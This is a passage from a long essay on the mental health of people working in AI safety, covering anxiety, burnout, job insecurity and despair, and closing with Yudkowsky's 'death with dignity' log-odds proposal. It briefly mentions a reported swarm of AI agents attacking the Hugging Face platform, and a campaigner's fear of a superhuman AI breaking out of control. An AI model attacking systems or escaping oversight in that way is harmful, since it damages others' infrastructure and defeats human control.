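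Only the sense of having no control is strictly anxiety. The undergraduate has burnout, and the engineer's loss of meaning is closer to despair. The other problems can still make anxiety worse. Someone with nobody nearby to talk to probably spends more time reading about AI alone, and someone who doubts their own judgement always has a reason to go back and check.

Ivanov gave no figures. A reader with no involvement in AI safety, who recognised all six problems in themselves, asked whether they were specific to the field. Ivanov replied that they were not unique to it but that he saw them far more often in his AI safety clients than in his others. Some of the list may therefore describe ambitious, bookish people who spend a lot of time on forums, whatever they worry about. One part of it may also be out of date, since another reader argued that public discussion had already made AI risk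 so familiar that only a very bad professional would take worry about it as a sign of paranoia.

### Why "consider the evidence" fails

The anxious woman's therapist made a mistake that Greenberg also warns about. In cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for anxiety, the therapist often asks the client to find the thought behind a worry and list the evidence for and against it. For example, a client whose friend has not replied to a message might think the friend no longer likes them. After the client writes down the friend's recent kindnesses and busy week, the thought usually seems less plausible, and the client feels better.

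Examining the evidence for a worry works because most everyday worries overstate the danger and the worried person has not looked at them carefully. Greenberg pointed out that people who fear an AI catastrophe have usually thought about the evidence a great deal and concluded that the danger is real. When a therapist asks them to consider it, they can reply that they already have. They may also conclude that the therapist has not understood, and feel lonelier than before.

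Even a successful exercise might not bring much relief. Someone who weighs the arguments again and cuts their estimated chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5% still believes there is a one in twenty chance of losing everyone they know.

The writer who spent every free second searching had in effect done the exercise alone. They found a survey with a median estimate of around 5%, and a forecasting tournament in which expert forecasters put the chance of extinction by AI below 1%. These numbers seemed reassuring until the writer remembered that some seasoned experts think doom within a few years is almost inevitable. Searching for evidence had become another form of checking. Reassurance from others has a similar weakness. When a 51-year-old professor told Mahajan that he was extremely likely to live into his thirties, another reader promptly asked for a numerical probability.

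The exercise may still suit people whose alarm came from others. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* warns that it is easy to panic by reflex on hearing respected people's predictions, and advises readers to work through the arguments before deciding how alarmed to be. A therapist can also avoid disputing the forecast and instead question a related belief that the client can test by the next morning, such as "if I don't look at my phone tonight, I'll miss something I need to know".

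### Whether great danger calls for great fear

If the belief survives scrutiny, it can seem to follow that the fear should survive too. Rodriguez put this to Greenberg as a question. She worries too much about plenty of small things, she said, but these problems are exceptionally big, so how much anxiety would be proportionate? Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. There is a substantial chance that AI will soon kill everyone or permanently take away human control.
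2. That would be far worse than almost anything else people fear.
3. Fear is appropriate when its strength matches the danger, counting both how likely and how bad it is.
4. So it is appropriate to be extremely afraid of AI.
5. People should feel the appropriate amount of fear for as long as the danger lasts.
6. So people should be extremely afraid all the time until the danger has passed.

Critics mostly dispute the claim about probability. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can estimate the chance well enough to guide policy, and a reader of *Mourning a life without AI* was very sceptical of the reasoning behind most doom scenarios. But the argument still has force at lower estimates, because even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to more than 80 million expected deaths by Gowers's method of counting lives.

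Few people dispute how bad extinction would be, but how it feels can depend on whose death they have in mind. The 24-year-old took some comfort in the thought that people have always died and their lives still had meaning. An engineer in their fifties, replying to the same post, was fatalistic about their own death but heartbroken for their children, who were in middle school.

People cannot always fear a danger in proportion to its size, because there is a limit to how afraid a person can be. A 10% chance of extinction means ten times as many expected deaths as a 1% chance, but nobody can be ten times as frightened. The parent of one critically ill child may already be as afraid as a person can be. If fear had to match expected deaths, someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% would both have to feel the maximum possible fear. It is easier to defend the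 more modest principle that larger dangers deserve more fear than smaller ones, within human limits, though this leaves open how much fear a given danger deserves.

The step to constant fear is the weakest part of the argument. Greenberg compared fear with grief. Three or four days after the death of someone they love, a person may eat breakfast without thinking about it, and be overwhelmed again in the afternoon. The loss is still as real at breakfast, but nobody would say that the person had made a mistake. Likewise, a danger that lasts for years need not call for constant fear. Someone could reply that a loss cannot be undone, while a catastrophe may still be preventable, so staying afraid has a purpose. This is a claim that the fear is useful, not that it is an accurate response to the danger, and it needs its own evidence.

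Rodriguez encountered this difference on the podcast. She still felt drawn to the idea that constant fear was correct because it was proportionate to the truth. Greenberg then described a thought experiment from the psychotherapist David Burns, in which a magic dial sets the strength of each emotion. Rodriguez saw at once that she would turn her fear a long way down, though not to zero, even if it fitted the facts.

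Suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. One tests AI models for a living. The other is like a parent who told Ivanov that they had learned about the danger only after their second child was born and could see no way to protect their children. Fear makes sense for both, because they face the same danger. The parent also kept thinking that they were responsible for their children's future suffering, but they recognised that this guilt was irrational, because they had not known about the danger when they chose to have children.

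Whether the fear helps is harder to say, and may differ between them. It may have helped the tester to begin. Some respondents to Greenberg's survey said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, which suggests that the alarm led them to act and then eased. In the written introduction to the episode, Rodriguez (2026) describes fear as an alarm meant to provoke short bursts of drastic action, not a state that people can live in productively for months or years.

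Some first-person accounts support this. The 21-year-old who recovered said that living in fight-or-flight had badly harmed their thinking, and that they now had more energy and better judgement. *Dying with Whimsy* describes learning to accept the possibility of disaster while staying motivated to prevent it, which left its writer feeling able to achieve things. In *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, a campaigner who wants PauseAI US to support people through a long struggle suspects that many colleagues tell themselves they only have to keep going for three years, after which they will have succeeded or died. The campaigner fears that some become so burnt out that they begin to see an upside to dying.

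All of these people have an interest in the answer, since each recommends the calmer state they reached or hope to build. No one has compared the work of frightened and calm researchers. Rodriguez still half believes that fear makes her work as hard as she would like to, and Greenberg concedes that being harsh with oneself often produces results, though it does a lot of psychological harm. Mahajan accepted that pain was not a necessary reaction but thought it reasonable in moderation, and he worried that deep calm could turn into an unfounded belief that everything will be fine. The 21-year-old agreed that calm can lead people to do less than they should if they are not careful. So occasional fear may well be useful to the tester, but constant fear probably isn't.

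The parent has less to gain from fear. One frightened evening might prompt them to write to a politician or donate, but after that, more fear changes little. It can also keep them awake and distract them from the children they are afraid for. It may make them value their time more, as it did for Mahajan, who began to hold hugs tighter, but a person can probably learn to do that from knowing the odds, without being afraid every day.

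People also move from one position to the other. The 15-year-old in Mahajan's thread can do very little about AI now but will soon choose what to study. The reader who wept at night at 21 was an AI safety researcher at 24. The fear may have brought them into the field, or they may have entered it anyway and lost a year of work to the fear. It is unclear from their comment which happened.

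## Burnout and whether the subject or the job causes it

The therapists Rodriguez consulted for 80,000 Hours told her that prolonged alarm turns into burnout more often the longer people work on existential risk. Some of their clients repeatedly give work everything they have, neglect their own needs and crash. One respondent to Greenberg's survey had "swung between being frantic and anxious" while working as hard as possible and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating".

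People in the field disagree about what causes burnout. Some blame the subject, because it is hard to rest when the work might prevent extinction. Others blame ordinary features of the job, such as long hours, competition for status and short contracts. The cause affects which remedies would help, since therapy would leave testing deadlines in place and longer contracts would not make AI less dangerous.

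### Frantic work and collapse

Overwork and collapse probably feed each other. A frightened person works flat out for weeks and then crashes. Tasks pile up while they recover, so they come back feeling guilty about the lost time and work flat out again. Greenberg thinks this is a bad strategy even for someone who cares only about results, and compares it to running a whole race at top speed. Athletes who want an Olympic medal take days off because constant strain would make them slower.

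He also sees a social cause. In a community that admires effort, people can end up competing over who works hardest, well past the point where anyone admires them for it. Rodriguez had believed she wanted to work harder purely to do more good, but when she thought about it, she realised she also wanted people to admire her and her manager to think well of her.

People can easily mistake the exhausted half of the cycle for laziness, as makataomu repeatedly did, and may respond by working harder. Makataomu warns that some cultures make the problem harder to notice, and was writing mainly for people who, like makataomu, are early in their careers and live far from AI safety networks. They may have no colleague nearby who would notice that something was wrong.

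The post also mentions many years of suicidal thoughts and low self-esteem. Burnout comes only from work, so these older problems are not burnout, although the strain of trying to enter the field may have made them worse.

People at the centre of the field burn out too. One participant in a residency programme spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a San Francisco Bay Area office used by people from many of the main AI safety organisations, and saw a fair amount of burnout there. Some people felt isolated, and others' lives outside work were clearly going badly.

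One of the other residents had arrived with good connections in the field, nearly certain they would make a major life change to work in it. They burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional career and gave up some of the AI safety work they had been doing. Workload alone did not seem to explain it. They had always found it hard to separate work from private life, and in the Bay Area colleagues talked about AI over lunch, housemates worked on it, and evening events covered the same subjects.

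But a person can become just as absorbed without such an office. One of the disguised clients in *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to ai safety* is Chang, the isolated researcher who raised alignment at his aunt's birthday party. He constantly checks what well-known AI safety figures post on Twitter, spends much of his time on LessWrong and podcasts, and has a tattoo of a paperclip. The tattoo refers to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys the world to make more of them. His case suggests that the subject can take over someone's life even without housemates or colleagues who share the interest, though he had sought out much the same conversation online.

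### Stress leave at the UK AI Security Institute

The *Financial Times* article *AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society* (22 September 2026) is the most detailed news report so far on burnout in the field. It covers people with established jobs, whereas many of the forum accounts come from students and newcomers.

Several staff at the UK AI Security Institute were on sick leave with stress and receiving counselling, according to SBS's *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*, a South Korean summary of a newspaper article. The newspaper's sources blamed the stress on tight schedules for testing unreleased models and on worry about how fast the technology was spreading and improving. They said morale had fallen and staff were burning out.

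Other summaries differ slightly. 이 (2026), in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*, attributes the explanation to four people and says that staff had taken leave or received counselling, so some may have done only one. None of the summaries gives a number for "several". Five such cases would be alarming in a team of 20 but could be normal in an organisation of several hundred.

A Google DeepMind employee told the newspaper that making AI safer felt like an impossible task. The employee said many people were confused, and were resigning or taking sick leave for their mental health. Some of the distress came from feeling a loss of control, and some from feeling that they were building something truly harmful. The employee referred to a dispute in April, when Google staff objected to the use of its AI models in classified work for the US military. Much of this distress is about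 taking part in harm, and a person could feel it without believing that AI will cause extinction.

A former researcher at the institute said recent advances had especially shocked people working on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical risks. AI models could now find flaws in code that people had missed and generate viruses that do not occur in nature. The researcher also saw something reckless in how companies were releasing the technology, and said people kept asking whether anything could stop it.

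Another remark from a former employee of the institute connects the subject with the job. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary, quotes this person as saying that staff who believe they are working on the most important problem in the world can end up with a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture and management. On this view, the belief harms staff largely through how people treat each other at work.

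The article appeared less than two weeks after Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic, when staff had unusual reason to feel alarmed and reporters had unusual reason to ask about it. Its anonymous sources described colleagues whose medical histories they may have known only partly. Their accounts are good evidence that some people were on leave and that colleagues connected this with both the schedule and the subject, but they cannot show which mattered more.

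### The case that the stakes cause burnout

Someone who believes AI may soon kill everyone has no natural point at which to stop work. Unlike an accountant who has finished a set of accounts, a researcher who prevents one failure still has all the others to think about. Rest is also harder to justify morally, because the time could be spent on the problem. Knowing that she has limits doesn't fully remove Rodriguez's guilt about resting.

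Short timelines make burnout worse. A doctor can plan an easier year after a hard one, but a researcher who expects 2027 and 2028 to be the decisive years has no easier year to plan for. Success is also hard to see. If no catastrophe happens, nobody will know whether a particular evaluation helped prevent one, so researchers may be especially prone to feeling ineffective. Some forum writers blame most burnout in the field on a lack of hope.

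If the subject causes burnout, people who do not work especially long hours should burn out too. A senior programme manager who has worked closely with people across the field reported such cases to the Constellation resident, and suspected that moral stakes made it harder for these people to disengage. The Financial Times' sources also fit this explanation, since the shock was greatest among specialists whose subjects had become more dangerous. But their testing workload may have grown for the same reason, so either the subject or the job could explain the pattern.

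A reader on the EA Forum wrote that trying to help with AI safety had brought on a visceral sadness about how badly the world sets its priorities. Work on animal welfare and poverty had not done this, though the reader thought they might just have got better at keeping those older causes at a distance. Another reader argued that people who think about catastrophe all day build up something like vicarious trauma, the distress that therapists and aid workers can develop from other people's suffering. This is plausible, but the parallel is inexact because aid workers meet people who have already been hurt, while most AI safety researchers work with arguments, experiments and forecasts.

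### The case that ordinary conditions cause it

People burned out in hospitals, schools and law firms long before AI safety existed as a field. The psychologists Christina Maslach and Michael Leiter trace burnout to a poor fit between person and job in six areas: workload, control, reward, community, fairness and values. In AI safety, it is easy to find problems in most of these areas that don't involve the risk of extinction.

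The institute's testers have a heavy workload and probably little control over its timing, since the companies choose when to release their models. Applicants work for months on proposals that funders reject. Some residents at Constellation felt isolated even in a crowded office. The DeepMind employee's objection to military work is a conflict of values that an engineer at an arms manufacturer might also experience.

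Poor management may be another cause. Several Constellation residents were surprised by basic problems in working with more senior people, including unclear expectations, sometimes poor communication, and dropped tasks that were not urgent. Some of these senior people were excellent in an emergency but unreliable otherwise. Even if AI turns out to be safe, a junior researcher who spends a week guessing what a manager wants is likely to end it tired and convinced that they have achieved little.

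Many members are also very young. Some students run their university's AI safety group like a full-time job and do the minimum needed to stay enrolled. They may not yet know how much work they can sustain or what they do well. A 20-year-old who worked the same way on a political campaign or a start-up would run a similar risk of burnout.

One EA Forum commenter, who does not work in AI safety, suspected that the subject gets too much of the blame for burnout, because people would rather believe they are suffering from facing humanity's greatest danger than from having poor boundaries and competing for status. The commenter accepted that the subject is surely part of the cause.

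It is fair to suspect that people blame the subject because that explanation is flattering, but a flattering explanation can be correct. Some people would also welcome the explanation that the job causes burnout. Those who think fears of extinction are exaggerated may be glad to hear that the fear has little to do with it. An employer has reason to prefer blaming the subject, since that would mean there is no need to hire more testers or train the managers.

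### Whether academics report the same problems

The same commenter compared Greenberg's survey with studies of early-career academics, who also work on difficult problems with weak work-life boundaries. If academics do as badly without thinking about extinction, the subject seems less likely to be the main cause. GPT, OpenAI's chatbot, collected the academic figures, so it is important to check where they came from and what each one measured.

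| Greenberg's survey, about 80 people | Early-career academics | Source of the academic figure |
|---|---|---|
| 68% had difficulty switching off | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns | *Nature*'s 2019 survey of 6,320 PhD students |
| 60% had imposter syndrome | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts | 302 Australian PhD students |
| 54% had anxiety or worry | 39.3% reported symptoms of an anxiety disorder; 17% had clinically significant symptoms | *Nature*'s survey of about 7,600 postdocs; a pooled analysis of studies of PhD students |
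| 32% felt lonely or isolated | 24% were severely or very severely lonely | 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin, during the COVID-19 pandemic |
| 29% had hopelessness or depression | 26.5% reported symptoms of a depressive disorder; 24% had clinically significant symptoms | The same postdoc survey; the same pooled analysis |
| 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns | The same postdoc survey |

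The two columns look similar. The gaps for depression and thoughts of leaving are small enough to be due to chance, since the academic figures fall within the margins of error (about 34 to 56% for the 45% figure).

But most of the rows compare answers to different questions. Greenberg's 45% includes people who had thought about working fewer hours, while the 51% counts only those who had thought about leaving. If his team had asked only about leaving, the figure would have been lower, and academics would look worse off. The questions about switching off also differ, because a person can rank work–life balance among their top five concerns without finding it hard to relax in the evening.

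The comparison on depression is also misleading. The 24% comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation among Ph.D. students* (Emily Satinsky and colleagues, 2021), which combined 16 studies of 23,469 students. The estimate's uncertainty range is 18 to 31%, and the studies used various questionnaires and cut-off scores. The commenter gave the correct percentage but described the sample as nine studies and 15,626 students, which is the sample for the review's anxiety estimate.

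A score for clinically significant symptoms is a stricter test than ticking "hopelessness or depression" on a list. The closest match in Greenberg's survey is therefore his remark that very few respondents seemed to have major depressive disorder, rather than the 29%. If "very few" means well below 24%, his respondents had less depression than PhD students. He gave no number, so the comparison is loose, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that work on extinction does unusual psychological damage.

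The academic samples also have weaknesses. *Nature*'s respondents chose to take part, as Greenberg's did, and a pandemic would make almost any group lonelier. One of the studies GPT found covered just 62 psychology students at a single Canadian university. The comparison shows that rates like those in Greenberg's survey are not unusual for ambitious young people in competitive research jobs, but it cannot show that the causes are the same.

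Another commenter thought the similarity supported the opposite conclusion. Academia is notorious for low pay, too many PhDs for the available posts and little job security. According to this commenter, AI safety has more money and lacks those pressures, but its people report anxiety, imposter syndrome and loneliness at similar or higher rates, so something else must be harming them, and the obvious candidate is the subject. The reasoning is sound if AI safety jobs really are secure.

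### How secure the jobs are

The first commenter replied with figures on employment. Nobody seems to have published a census of the field that separates permanent staff from people on fixed-term contracts, fellowships, independent grants or no income. 80,000 Hours has collected career data since 2024 but does not seem to have published totals by type of employment.

Organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, by one estimate, which is probably too low by a few thousand. People who run talent programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026, plus about 300 on other fellowships.

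The first figure is the number of people at one time, while the second is the number of places over a year, many of them short or part-time. If every fellowship were full-time and lasted three months, 2,300 to 2,800 places would equal 575 to 700 people working all year. That is more than half of 1,100, but only about 14 to 18% of a workforce of 4,000. Temporary work is therefore a substantial part of the field, but the raw figures exaggerate its share.

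Admission has also become harder. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and more recently between 4 and 7%. Its co-director has said that many rejected applicants are capable researchers with no better option. If each of four applications had an independent 15% chance of success, an applicant would have about a 48% chance of getting in at least once. At 5%, that falls to about 19%. Real applicants improve, and some have much better chances than others, but the calculation illustrates how many competent people can expect only rejections.

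MATS participants face further selection after they are admitted. In earlier cohorts, 63% applied straight afterwards for grants to continue independently for at least four months. More recently, about 75% have moved on to an extension of six to twelve months, which in 2024 required them to win outside funding. MATS followed one group of 18 people after their extension. Five months later, six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. That is 17% unemployed, but with so few people the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 39%.

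Among 647 alumni of nine relatively advanced fellowships, only 21.5% had done another such fellowship at some point, and only 11.1% had done one afterwards. About 80% of MATS alumni remain in AI safety. The commenter took this to mean that people circulate among temporary positions, but they may equally have found lasting jobs.

Employers told MATS in late 2025 that they mostly wanted senior people who could work with almost no supervision, while the large AI companies filled many posts from within. Newcomers therefore compete for a small number of junior jobs. A postdoc usually lasts a year or more, but fellowships often last nine weeks to five months, so fellows may have to start applying for their next position soon after they arrive. The pay can be good, but that does little to reassure someone who doesn't know where they will live in a few months.

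These figures seriously weaken the argument that AI safety lacks academia's pressures. They matter most for people entering the field, and much less for the institute's testers or the DeepMind employee, who already had jobs. If working conditions explain burnout in both groups, newcomers must be burning out from repeated selection, and established staff from tight schedules, weak management or conflicts of values. The subject may also contribute more to burnout among established staff, who see the most alarming results first.

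### What would separate the explanations

A useful study would compare otherwise similar people who differ in one respect. It would draw them from complete staff lists, give them all the same burnout questionnaire, and record their working hours, contract length, recent applications and estimated probability of doom.

| Comparison | If the stakes matter most | If conditions matter most |
|---|---|---|
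| Safety researchers and product engineers at one company, with similar hours and contracts | Safety researchers are more burnt out | Both groups are about equally burnt out |
| Fellows and permanent staff who are equally worried about AI | Both groups are about equally burnt out | Fellows are more burnt out |
| Members of one team with high and low probabilities of doom | Those with high estimates are more burnt out | Their estimates make little difference |

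The first comparison can mislead if it adjusts for working hours. Suppose that safety researchers work 55 hours a week because they are afraid, product engineers work 45, and the extra ten hours cause all of the extra burnout. A statistician who compares only people with equal hours will find no difference between the groups and may conclude that the subject is harmless, even though fear caused the long hours. The study should report the difference both before and after adjusting for hours. If a large gap disappears after the adjustment, the stakes probably cause burnout through the workload, much as the institute's former employee suggested they do through culture and management.

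People who choose AI safety may also have been more anxious or more driven to begin with. To check this, researchers would have to survey applicants before they enter the field and again a year or two later. They could also compare the last few people admitted to selective fellowships with the first few rejected, since the two groups are probably much alike. If the rejected applicants become more distressed, the selection process itself does harm. If those admitted do worse, the work or the environment is the more likely cause.

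An experiment on contracts would give stronger evidence. A funder with more good candidates than it can fund could randomly give some fellows twelve months of support and others three. Both groups would face the same news about AI, so any difference in burnout would come from the longer contract. An employer could test workload similarly by giving some randomly chosen teams more staff or longer deadlines.

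The Constellation resident has started a smaller interview project on how work in AI safety changes relationships with family, partners, friends and former colleagues. Where possible, the interviewers will also speak to some of those people, who knew the worker before the move into AI safety and may be able to say whether the exhaustion began with the new job. The project has no comparison group from another demanding profession, so it cannot show how much of any change is particular to AI safety. The resident accepts that other high-pressure fields may produce many of the same patterns.

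## Despair and the case for working on at low odds

Forum writers who blame burnout on a lack of hope may mean that the burned-out person thinks a catastrophe is now very likely, feels that nothing they do can help, or has stopped trying. The three often occur together, but each can occur alone, and what helps with one may not help with the others.

### Low odds, hopelessness and giving up

Believing the odds are low is different from feeling hopeless or giving up. New evidence can change the belief, but the feeling may not respond to evidence at all. People give up either by leaving the problem alone or by keeping the job but not trying anymore.

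Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* collected statements in September 2026 from several researchers who gave grim odds but showed no sign of giving up. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone dies as a result of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at about 50%. He doesn't expect his estimate to fall below 10% or rise above 90% before the danger has passed or killed everyone. Drake Thomas, who works on risk and safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his shares in the company for a 1% higher chance of survival, which makes sense only if he thinks the outcome can still change.

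Elliot Callender, the protest organiser, is more pessimistic. He told Marketplace that a superhuman AI would need to break out only once for it to be "game over", so he has decided to spend the rest of his life trying to prevent that. He had demonstrated outside OpenAI for more than a month and was planning protests at the US Capitol. His remarks show that someone can be very frightened of the outcome and keep going, though they give little indication of his mood.

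Others can be cheerful. Scammell and DivineMango quote a forum writer, TurnTrout, who supposes that the world is probably doomed and asks which theorem about rational agents requires anyone to be glum. They also quote the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who feels about a terrifying problem roughly as a climber feels about a cliff with no obvious route up. Someone with that temperament could expect doom and still enjoy the work, so their good mood would not show that they secretly doubted the estimate.

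Suppose a model tester puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, thinks her tests are useful, and has barely got out of bed for three weeks. Her beliefs about AI don't explain her state, though her colleagues may assume that the subject has distressed her. Persuading her that the risk is 1% would not get her out of bed. She should see a doctor. If she is off work for months, it may look as if she has given up, but she would be working if she could.

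People also give up without feeling hopeless. One forum writer describes a brilliant mathematician who had planned to work on alignment after graduate school. He became convinced that much suffering comes from how people react to events, and turned to acceptance and meditation. He now seems happier and more fulfilled, and seems to have stopped working on alignment. The forum writer thinks this is a shame and calls him demoralised, but he sounds content in the description. The account is second-hand, so the mathematician might tell it differently.

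People can easily confuse low odds with the belief that their own work makes no difference. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts from April, asks whether the AI safety community has passed the point after which doom is both likely and effectively outside its control. The writer's answer is no, but it seemed to them a sign of a darker outlook that the question felt unavoidable. How likely doom is and whether the community can affect it are separate questions. One person may think doom 90% likely but believe that a good treaty could still prevent it. Another may think it 10% likely but believe that five executives will decide the matter whatever anyone else does. The second person has more reason to feel that their work is pointless, despite seeing better odds.

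### Whether a lack of hope causes burnout

The forum post *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* argues that burnout usually comes from a lack of hope, not overwork. In this account, people burn out because they are working on something they don't expect to succeed, and they expect to die if it fails. The writer's main evidence is that many people they know took weeks or months off and came back with exactly the same problem.

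This is reasonable evidence that those people were not simply tired. It is weaker evidence that they lacked hope, because a bad manager, a contract about to end or untreated depression would still affect them after a holiday. People who recovered after a month off would also have had less reason to discuss the problem with the writer.

Greenberg's survey casts some doubt on the forum writer's claim that burnout usually involves a lack of hope. In the survey, 59% of respondents reported burnout and 29% reported hopelessness or depression. Even if everyone in the second group was also burnt out, they would make up only 49% of the burnt-out respondents, and the real share was probably smaller. But the survey is too rough to refute the claim. The forum writer might also mean only that people doubt their project will work, and some people with that doubt may not tick a box marked "hopelessness".

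The forum writer notes that hopelessness can be a symptom of depression as well as a cause, and suggests two ways to tell which it is.

The first is whether the person feels hopeless about most plans, including those unrelated to AI safety. If so, the feeling is likely to be a symptom. If only AI safety seems hopeless, it may be the cause.

A second way to tell whether depression and hopelessness about AI safety are related is to compare when each occurred. If the person was once depressed but hopeful about AI safety, or hopeless about AI safety but otherwise well, the two are probably unrelated. A researcher who felt fine for years while giving every alignment plan low odds should look for another explanation if they become depressed.

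Both checks are useful, but the first can mislead here because an AI catastrophe would ruin nearly every other plan as well. Someone who expects one within five years may feel hopeless about having children, saving for a pension or finishing a doctorate purely because of AI, and the check would wrongly suggest that depression came first. It would probably work better with plans for the coming week. A forecast of catastrophe in 2031 does not easily explain why someone no longer wants to have dinner with a close friend.

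The second check assumes that an estimate begins to affect people when they accept it. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, written after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a forum reader describes a delay of about four years. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* frightened and convinced them in 2022, but the danger didn't feel very real and they did little about it. They later came to prefer more moderate views of the risk. Extinction or a serious loss of control in the next few years felt plausible to them only after the attack. If this reader became depressed now, the dates would suggest that AI was not the cause, since they had known the argument for years and been well. It would be better to ask when the danger began to feel real.

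The most doubtful part of the forum writer's advice is the claim that exercise, meditation and medication are unlikely to fix the problem if its cause is hopelessness. The person who sought counselling after their timelines shortened found that antidepressants helped. One case can't show how often that happens, but it suggests that a person shouldn't skip treatment just because their hopelessness seems justified.

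The post advises people to first estimate how likely their work is to help with AI safety, and to stop if the chance is too small. This is sensible, but people who feel hopeless are badly placed to make the estimate, because the mood that led them to question their work also affects their judgment of it. They would do better to ask a colleague who knows the work, or to wait until they have slept and eaten properly for a few weeks.

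Some people decide their work is worthwhile and still find it dispiriting, because it will probably fail. The forum writer thinks this is common, since people did not evolve to be motivated by expected value, the average result of a gamble over many repetitions. Yudkowsky made the best-known attempt to solve this problem.

### Yudkowsky's proposal to count bits of survival

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment non-profit he co-founded, had a new strategy of "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. He thought the chances of survival were so low that doubling them would "only take them from 0% to 0%" when rounded to the nearest percentage point.

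He did not recommend stopping. He argued roughly as follows:

1. Survival is almost certainly out of reach, so people who stake their feelings on it will be disappointed and may lose the will to work.
2. People can still improve the odds slightly, and they can know that they have done so even if everyone dies.
3. They should therefore treat those improvements as the goal, and call them "dignity".
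4. If the pessimists turn out to be wrong about something fundamental, humanity will be better able to use the opportunity if people have been making real improvements all along.

Yudkowsky proposed measuring dignity with the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. If *p* is the chance of survival, then

log odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

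A gain of one bit means that the odds have doubled. Raising a probability from 1% to 2% moves the odds from 1/99 (about 0.0101) to 2/98 (about 0.0204), which is 2.02 times as much, so the gain is log₂ 2.02, or about 1.01 bits. Raising it from 50% to 51% moves the odds from 1 to 51/49 (about 1.041), so the gain is log₂ 1.041, or about 0.06 bits.

The table compares these gains with the expected number of lives saved, assuming a population of eight billion.

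| Change in the chance of survival | Gain in log odds | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.002% | 1.00 bits | 80,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 1.00 bits | 8 million |
| 1% to 2% | 1.01 bits | 80 million |
| 10% to 11% | 0.15 bits | 80 million |
| 50% to 51% | 0.06 bits | 80 million |
| 98% to 99% | 1.01 bits | 80 million |

The top rows show why this scale appeals to a very pessimistic person. An improvement from 0.1% to 0.2% looks negligible on an ordinary scale, but on this one it is a full bit, the same as an improvement from 50% to about 67%.

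Small improvements can also add up. If the chance of survival is 0.1% and ten separate efforts each double the odds, it rises to about 51%. The first doubling adds only a tenth of a percentage point, while the tenth adds about 17 points. The early contributors would therefore see almost no change, even though the later gains depend on their work. Yudkowsky warned readers not to get their hopes up. He expected a handful of projects to produce a few such doublings, bad news to cancel them, and everyone to die.

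In much of the post, Yudkowsky warns against false hope. People who can't bear the odds may say that some awkward fact must be false, since otherwise everyone is doomed anyway, and plan on that basis. He complains that they do this repeatedly without keeping count. If someone assumes away five problems, and each had an even chance of being real, their plan applies only to a world with about a 3% probability. He thought such plans often did active harm, because their inventors dismissed every objection with the same argument.

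He also said that he had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, and that he had burned himself out to some degree and did not regret it. By 2022 his estimate had fallen, which made him sad. He was still working, but he was taking some time partly off and trying a little less hard.

But he worked hardest when a bit added the most to the chance of survival. A bit earned when the chance is 50% raises it by about 17 percentage points, while a bit earned at 0.1% raises it by a tenth of a point. His effort was what you would expect from someone who cared about the chance itself, rather than the bits, and used the log odds to keep their spirits up.

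### Objections to the measure

A commenter on the post objected that log odds can give bad advice when results are uncertain. Suppose one plan is sure to give a 0.5% chance of survival, while another is equally likely to give 0.1% or 1%, which averages 0.55%. The second plan gives a slightly better chance of survival, but its average log odds are lower, at about −8.3 against −7.6, so a person who maximised average log odds would choose the first.

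Someone trying to maximize the log odds of survival could also have a reason to avoid finding things out. If they think the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, they put survival at 0.55%, or log odds of about −7.5 bits. Learning which figure is right would lower their log odds to −8.3 on average, a loss of 0.8 bits, even though only their knowledge would have changed. That incentive would conflict with the proposal's aim of keeping people in touch with reality.

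Yudkowsky replied that log odds are a guide for the short term, and compared them to a gambler's bankroll. A gambler who expects many more chances to bet should not stake the whole bankroll on a 51% chance of doubling it, because a loss would end the betting, and should look for gains that can build on each other. In the long run, he wrote, the aim is the probability of survival itself. This answers most of the objection. When the effect of each plan is known, log odds and probability rank the plans in the same order, since a higher chance of survival means higher log odds. The rankings can differ when the effects are uncertain, and then people should use the probability.

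Another objection is that high stakes don't justify working on a problem with no solution. One commenter imagined a person who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. As the evidence against time machines grows, the person can't give up because so much is at stake, though they would do better to build something possible. The commenter offered this in defence of Yudkowsky, as a reason to choose realistic goals, but it can also count against working on alignment at all. Whether it does depends on whether the work improves the odds. By the same arithmetic as before, raising them by 0.01 percentage points is worth 800,000 expected lives, while work that doesn't raise them is worth nothing, however high the stakes. Nobody can measure which of these a particular project does.

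### How readers took the post

Many readers objected more to the post's mood than to its mathematics. The first reply rejected the idea of helping humanity die with dignity as emotionally "tantamount to giving up". One reader said the post had brought them to tears. Another wrote that they could not accept such a message without feeling terrible and were going out to drink. Someone else expected the post to strongly demotivate some people and harm others, but still thought Yudkowsky should be free to say what he believed.

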